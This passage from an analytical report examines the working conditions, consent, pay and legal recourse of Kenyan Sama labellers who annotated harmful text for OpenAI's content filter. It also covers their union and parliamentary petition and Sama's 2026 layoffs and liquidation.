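Whether the pay was fair depends partly on what the workers had agreed to do. To give informed consent, people need to know what they will read, who wants it labeled and why, and have a realistic way to stop. The Nairobi labelers seem to have learned about the content mostly by reading it, and they found out about the client and the product late. Sama and OpenAI have never shown that the workers could refuse the work without being worse off.

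### Whether the workers gave informed consent

Kairu and Mulinya did not join Sama to read about violence or abuse. Kairu started in May 2021, six months before the OpenAI project, and told The Wall Street Journal that Sama had promised him skills, training and a career. Mulinya answered a LinkedIn advertisement for a team leader, and his team labeled street scenes until the job changed in November. In the petition, the four men said Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job", as quoted in Condia's *Kenyan content moderators behind ChatGPT ask Parliament to probe Open AI*.

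Kairu's original contract predated OpenAI's commission, so it could hardly have described the project. What Sama told people when it moved them to the new work matters more, but neither Perrigo nor the Journal's podcast describes a briefing or a consent form. The explicit-content bonus suggests that agents had some warning, at least once they saw it on a payslip, though they could have expected explicit text without expecting child abuse. The passages also grew longer over time, so people who accepted the work in November had agreed to something milder than what came later.

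Kairu and Mulinya did not know at first that OpenAI was the client, or where the texts came from. At least one person at Sama knew the client by early March 2022, because she asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a passage. The name would have meant little to most people in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Knowing it would have mattered more to anyone with a complaint, since workers can't complain to a client about poor counseling if they don't know who the client is.

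According to the podcast, the men worked for five months without being sure what they were helping to build. OpenAI probably could not have described ChatGPT to them in November 2021, but it could have explained that the labels would train a filter, which would have given them a reason for reading the material.

OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that workers could opt out of any work without penalty. Neither Perrigo nor the podcast describes anyone who tried. An agent who moved to an ordinary project would have lost the monthly bonus for explicit content. Sama could reasonably answer that the bonus should stop when the explicit work does, but the workers who most needed the money would still have found it hardest to opt out. Sama's records of transfers during those five months would show whether anyone did.

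The workers' objection when the project ended is the best evidence that they were willing, better than anything they signed at the start. By then they had been reading the passages for about three months and knew the content better than any contract could have explained it. But the account of their objection is one employee's recollection of a meeting, and people can want to keep an income without accepting the counseling that comes with it.

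### How they judged their own contribution

After ChatGPT came out, Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that he was very proud of having helped to keep it safe. His pride is all the more surprising because his brother reportedly lost work to ChatGPT. Okinyi added that he always asks himself, "Was my input worth what I received in return?" His complaint is about the terms of the work. He does not say that OpenAI should have done without the filter or that nobody should do this work.

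OpenAI's spokesperson agreed that the work had value, telling ITWeb Africa that the efforts of its researchers and annotation workers, "in Kenya and around the world", had been "immensely valuable". OpenAI did not estimate what the Nairobi teams in particular had added. Sama made the project sound smaller, saying in The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI". That may describe the image pilot, but it poorly describes the three text contracts and the five months of labels that OpenAI confirms it used.

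The labelers helped make ChatGPT safer, but some of the coverage gives them too much of the credit. The filter was one of several safeguards, and OpenAI also used RLHF to train the chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Other labeling firms may also have contributed, though Perrigo could not establish whether any had. Hao says in the podcast that developers have to keep updating such filters because users keep finding new ways to abuse chatbots. The labels from 2022 therefore probably matter much less to ChatGPT now than they did at its launch.

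Hao argues that ChatGPT became so popular partly because it rarely produced the kind of output that had embarrassed earlier chatbots. Okinyi's pride in his team's work is reasonable on the evidence, though the team's exact share of the credit is impossible to work out.

### The argument that OpenAI exploited them

Mercy Mutemi, the Kenyan lawyer who represented the petitioners, put the case for exploitation most directly. If technology companies do not take the precautions needed to protect workers, she wrote, "that's exploitation not investment" (Truthout quotes her under the name Mercy Sumbi). Spelled out, the argument against OpenAI looks something like this:

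1. The labels were useful to OpenAI.
2. The work harmed some of the people who produced them.
3. Those people did not get adequate warning, protection or pay.
4. OpenAI shares responsibility for this, although Sama employed them.
5. Therefore OpenAI took unfair advantage of them.

Nobody seriously denies that the labels were useful. A defender of OpenAI could say that these particular workers added little, because the company might have bought similar labels from another firm. But most employees are replaceable, and an employer can still mistreat them. Perrigo mentions that OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion in January 2023. The roughly $150,000 in contracts comes to about 0.0005 percent of that. This percentage is weak evidence for critics who want to show how little the workers received, or for defenders who want to show how small their part was, because the valuation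 reflected what investors expected from years of future business.

The case for harm rests on whether the risk was serious and the companies could have foreseen it, even if not every labeler fell ill. This answers the best objection, which is that only a few people have testified and no clinician is known to have assessed them. The companies could have foreseen the risk because Facebook had agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to American moderators who said their work had caused PTSD and similar conditions, and Sama was already moderating Facebook posts in Nairobi.

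The objection that the workers wanted these jobs is harder to answer, because they would have earned less if OpenAI had never come to Nairobi. But people can gain from a deal and still get unfair terms, as when a driver charges someone stranded in a desert a year's wages for a lift to the nearest town. Mathenge similarly told The Standard that he welcomed investors who create jobs for young people, but that those people need a decent work environment.

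The more practical version of the objection, that clients will go elsewhere if Kenyan labor becomes more expensive, isn't very convincing for this project. Doubling the explicit-content bonus for 36 people over five months would have cost $12,600, or about 8 percent of what OpenAI says the contracts were worth. OpenAI would hardly have abandoned the filter over that amount. Better counseling would have cost more, but probably not enough to change the decision.

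OpenAI defends itself by saying that Sama managed the workers' pay and mental health. Sama marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company, and OpenAI was paying it several times what the workers took home, so OpenAI had some reason to expect good conditions. But OpenAI chose the texts and the categories, and it was in the best position to know what the next batch contained. It also told ITWeb Africa that it establishes and shares its own "ethical and wellness standards" for data annotators, and by setting those standards it accepted that it was partly responsible for their welfare. Sama was more to blame, since it set the pay and hired the counselors, but OpenAI could have asked how the workers were coping while the project was still running.

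The argument is strongest on warning and care. It is weaker on wages alone, because the workers plainly preferred the job to their alternatives.

### Hao's comparison with colonial empires

In *Empire of AI*, Hao includes the Kenyan labelers in her argument that AI companies resemble colonial empires. She says the companies take resources that other people produced, such as writing and personal data, depend on cheap labor in poorer countries, and justify this by promising progress for everyone. She acknowledges that the companies do not use the open violence of colonial rule.

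Hao says in the podcast that technology companies like Kenya because wages are low, unemployment is high and an educated workforce speaks English "because of colonization". Mutemi, a Kenyan campaigner, told ITWeb Africa that Kenyans were tired of being "big tech's cash cow" while the profits went overseas. A speaker in 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, an article about Kenya's Data Labelers Association, likens technology firms to the companies of the British Empire.

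Tech Policy Press also took up the theme, titling its interview with Hao *Decolonizing the Future*. In the best-known challenge to the book, the blogger Andy Masley showed in late 2025 that Hao had greatly overstated how much water a planned data center in Chile would use compared with a nearby city's population. The mistake came from a mix-up of units, and Hao issued a correction. The error weakens her evidence about natural resources but has no bearing on what Okinyi told her.

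Hao's comparison to empires doesn't fully fit Nairobi, because empires held their colonies by force, whereas Kenya makes its own labor law and Sama itself canceled the contracts with OpenAI. A simpler explanation may cover most of the facts. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive*, Jessica Pidoux, the director of the Swiss nonprofit Personaldata.io, describes subcontractors profiting from countries that enforce workers' rights less strictly. That explanation requires only weak enforcement and a large gap in wages. Hao's comparison adds something where foreign companies can influence Kenya's lawmakers, and what followed the petition is some evidence that they can.

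### The union, the petition and parliament

The workers began to organize before they went to parliament. In May 2023, people who had moderated content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed what became the African Content Moderators Union, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging unfair termination*. Mulinya told The Wall Street Journal that he and his colleagues had met people at other companies who had the same experiences. More than 150 workers had joined by July. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) also covers the ChatGPT workers as part of a movement that includes moderators for TikTok and Meta.

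The union later worked with Personaldata.io to map where African data goes, from 39 countries to subcontractors and then to clients, including OpenAI. This addresses one of the labelers' original problems, that they did not know who they were working for.

Kairu, Mathenge, Mulinya and Okinyi submitted the petition in July 2023, with support from Foxglove, a British nonprofit that campaigns on technology. They asked the National Assembly's petitions committee to investigate Sama, other outsourcing companies and the Labor Ministry's role, Citizen Digital reported. According to Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content*, they also wanted the state to withdraw licenses and regulate the outsourcing of harmful work, and parliament to amend the Employment Act and the law on occupational health.

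It is unclear whether the committee ever reported on the petition. A status list from the Parliament of Kenya (2026) shows that the committee tabled its report on an unrelated petition, from a consumer group, sixteen months after it reached the House in November 2022. At that pace, the labelers would have had an answer by about November 2024, so ordinary delay would not explain a report still missing two years later.

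Other parts of parliament were more interested in attracting outsourcing work. *ICT committee wants digital reforms, in talks over BPO market opportunity* (Adar, 2024) reports that members of the National Assembly's communications committee visited Sama in April 2024 and promised legal reforms to help Kenya win more of the $262 billion world outsourcing market. Four former Sama employees were asking parliament to investigate the company, but a different committee was responsible for their petition, so the visit doesn't prove that parliament had dismissed it.

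A bill that followed later that year would make outsourcing firms liable for their employees' claims, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, but 35 technology workers went to court to stop it. In their case, described in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*, they argue that Meta and Sama lobbied for the change after losing an appeal in September 2024. They also say that Kenya's president promised in December 2024 to protect Sama from lawsuits, and that the majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed.

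A bill making outsourcing firms liable could still protect Sama if it makes the contractor liable instead of the client. Foreign clients would then have less to fear from Kenyan courts, and Sama could keep them more easily. The workers' claims about lobbying come from their own court filing and need independent confirmation, but if there was a threat to withdraw investment, it supports Hao's view of the companies' power.

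OpenAI's public response to the petition went no further than its statement to ITWeb Africa. The company said data annotation should happen "humanely and willingly" and referred to its standards for annotators, without explaining what they require or when they took effect. If they already applied in 2021, OpenAI failed to ensure that Sama met them. OpenAI may instead have written them later, possibly in response to the workers' complaints, though it did not present them that way.

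### Conditions in 2026 and the end of Sama

Workers elsewhere in the industry were still making similar complaints in 2026. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) draws on a survey distributed through encrypted Telegram and WhatsApp groups, and on direct contact with workers. The workers describe software that scores them on speed, accuracy and idle time, and say the scores affect their bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. Some spent months "on the bench", as at Sama, and were expected to stay available. A former moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region had to quickly judge material from the war there, and says ambiguous posts lowered reviewers' scores and bonuses.

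AlgorithmWatch does not say how many people answered, and it quotes or describes fewer than ten. People in such groups may also be more dissatisfied than other workers. The survey is good evidence that these practices exist in Kenya, but it can't show how common they are. The bench also gives workers good reason not to use the right to opt out, because they may wait months without pay for another project. According to AlgorithmWatch, the workers want better treatment rather than an end to the jobs, which was Mathenge's position three years earlier.

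On April 16, 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract. Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Sama had stopped moderating content for Meta but had continued to label AI data for it. These jobs had no connection with OpenAI. In *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, the labor rights group Equidem accused Meta of cutting its ties to escape accountability. That is possible, but clients also end contracts for ordinary commercial reasons.

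On November 9, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. He relied on a letter to creditors in which the company cited lawsuits. Litigation was probably only part of the cause, since Sama had lost a contract seven months earlier that supported more than a thousand jobs.

The lawsuits known to involve Sama come from its work for Meta. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued both companies in 2022 over working conditions, and a larger group sued over the loss of their jobs in 2023. According to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases against Meta could go ahead in Kenya. The court did not decide whether Meta was liable. In another case, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama, according to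 Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is 120 million shillings each, or more than $900,000.

In a liquidation, the company's remaining assets go to its creditors in an order set by law. Secured lenders and employees owed certain wages usually come near the front. People seeking damages for psychological injury usually come later and may recover only a fraction of an award, or nothing. The Facebook moderators can at least continue their case against Meta, which has plenty of money.

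The OpenAI labelers are in a weaker legal position. They took their complaints to parliament, which cannot award them damages, and none of the cases above concerns their work. Kenya's Employment Act generally allows three years to bring a claim, and Sama delivered its last labels to OpenAI in March 2022, so a new claim against Sama would probably be too late, even if the company had money left to pay damages. A claim against OpenAI would face similar time limits, and the workers would also have to persuade a court that a client can be liable for how its contractor treated them.

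The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organization, is calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the organization's argument that workers are left to seek redress from a contractor while the client benefits. The argument was about Meta, but it applies equally to the OpenAI project. If parliament makes contractors liable in place of their clients, the next group of workers whose employer goes out of business may have no one to sue.
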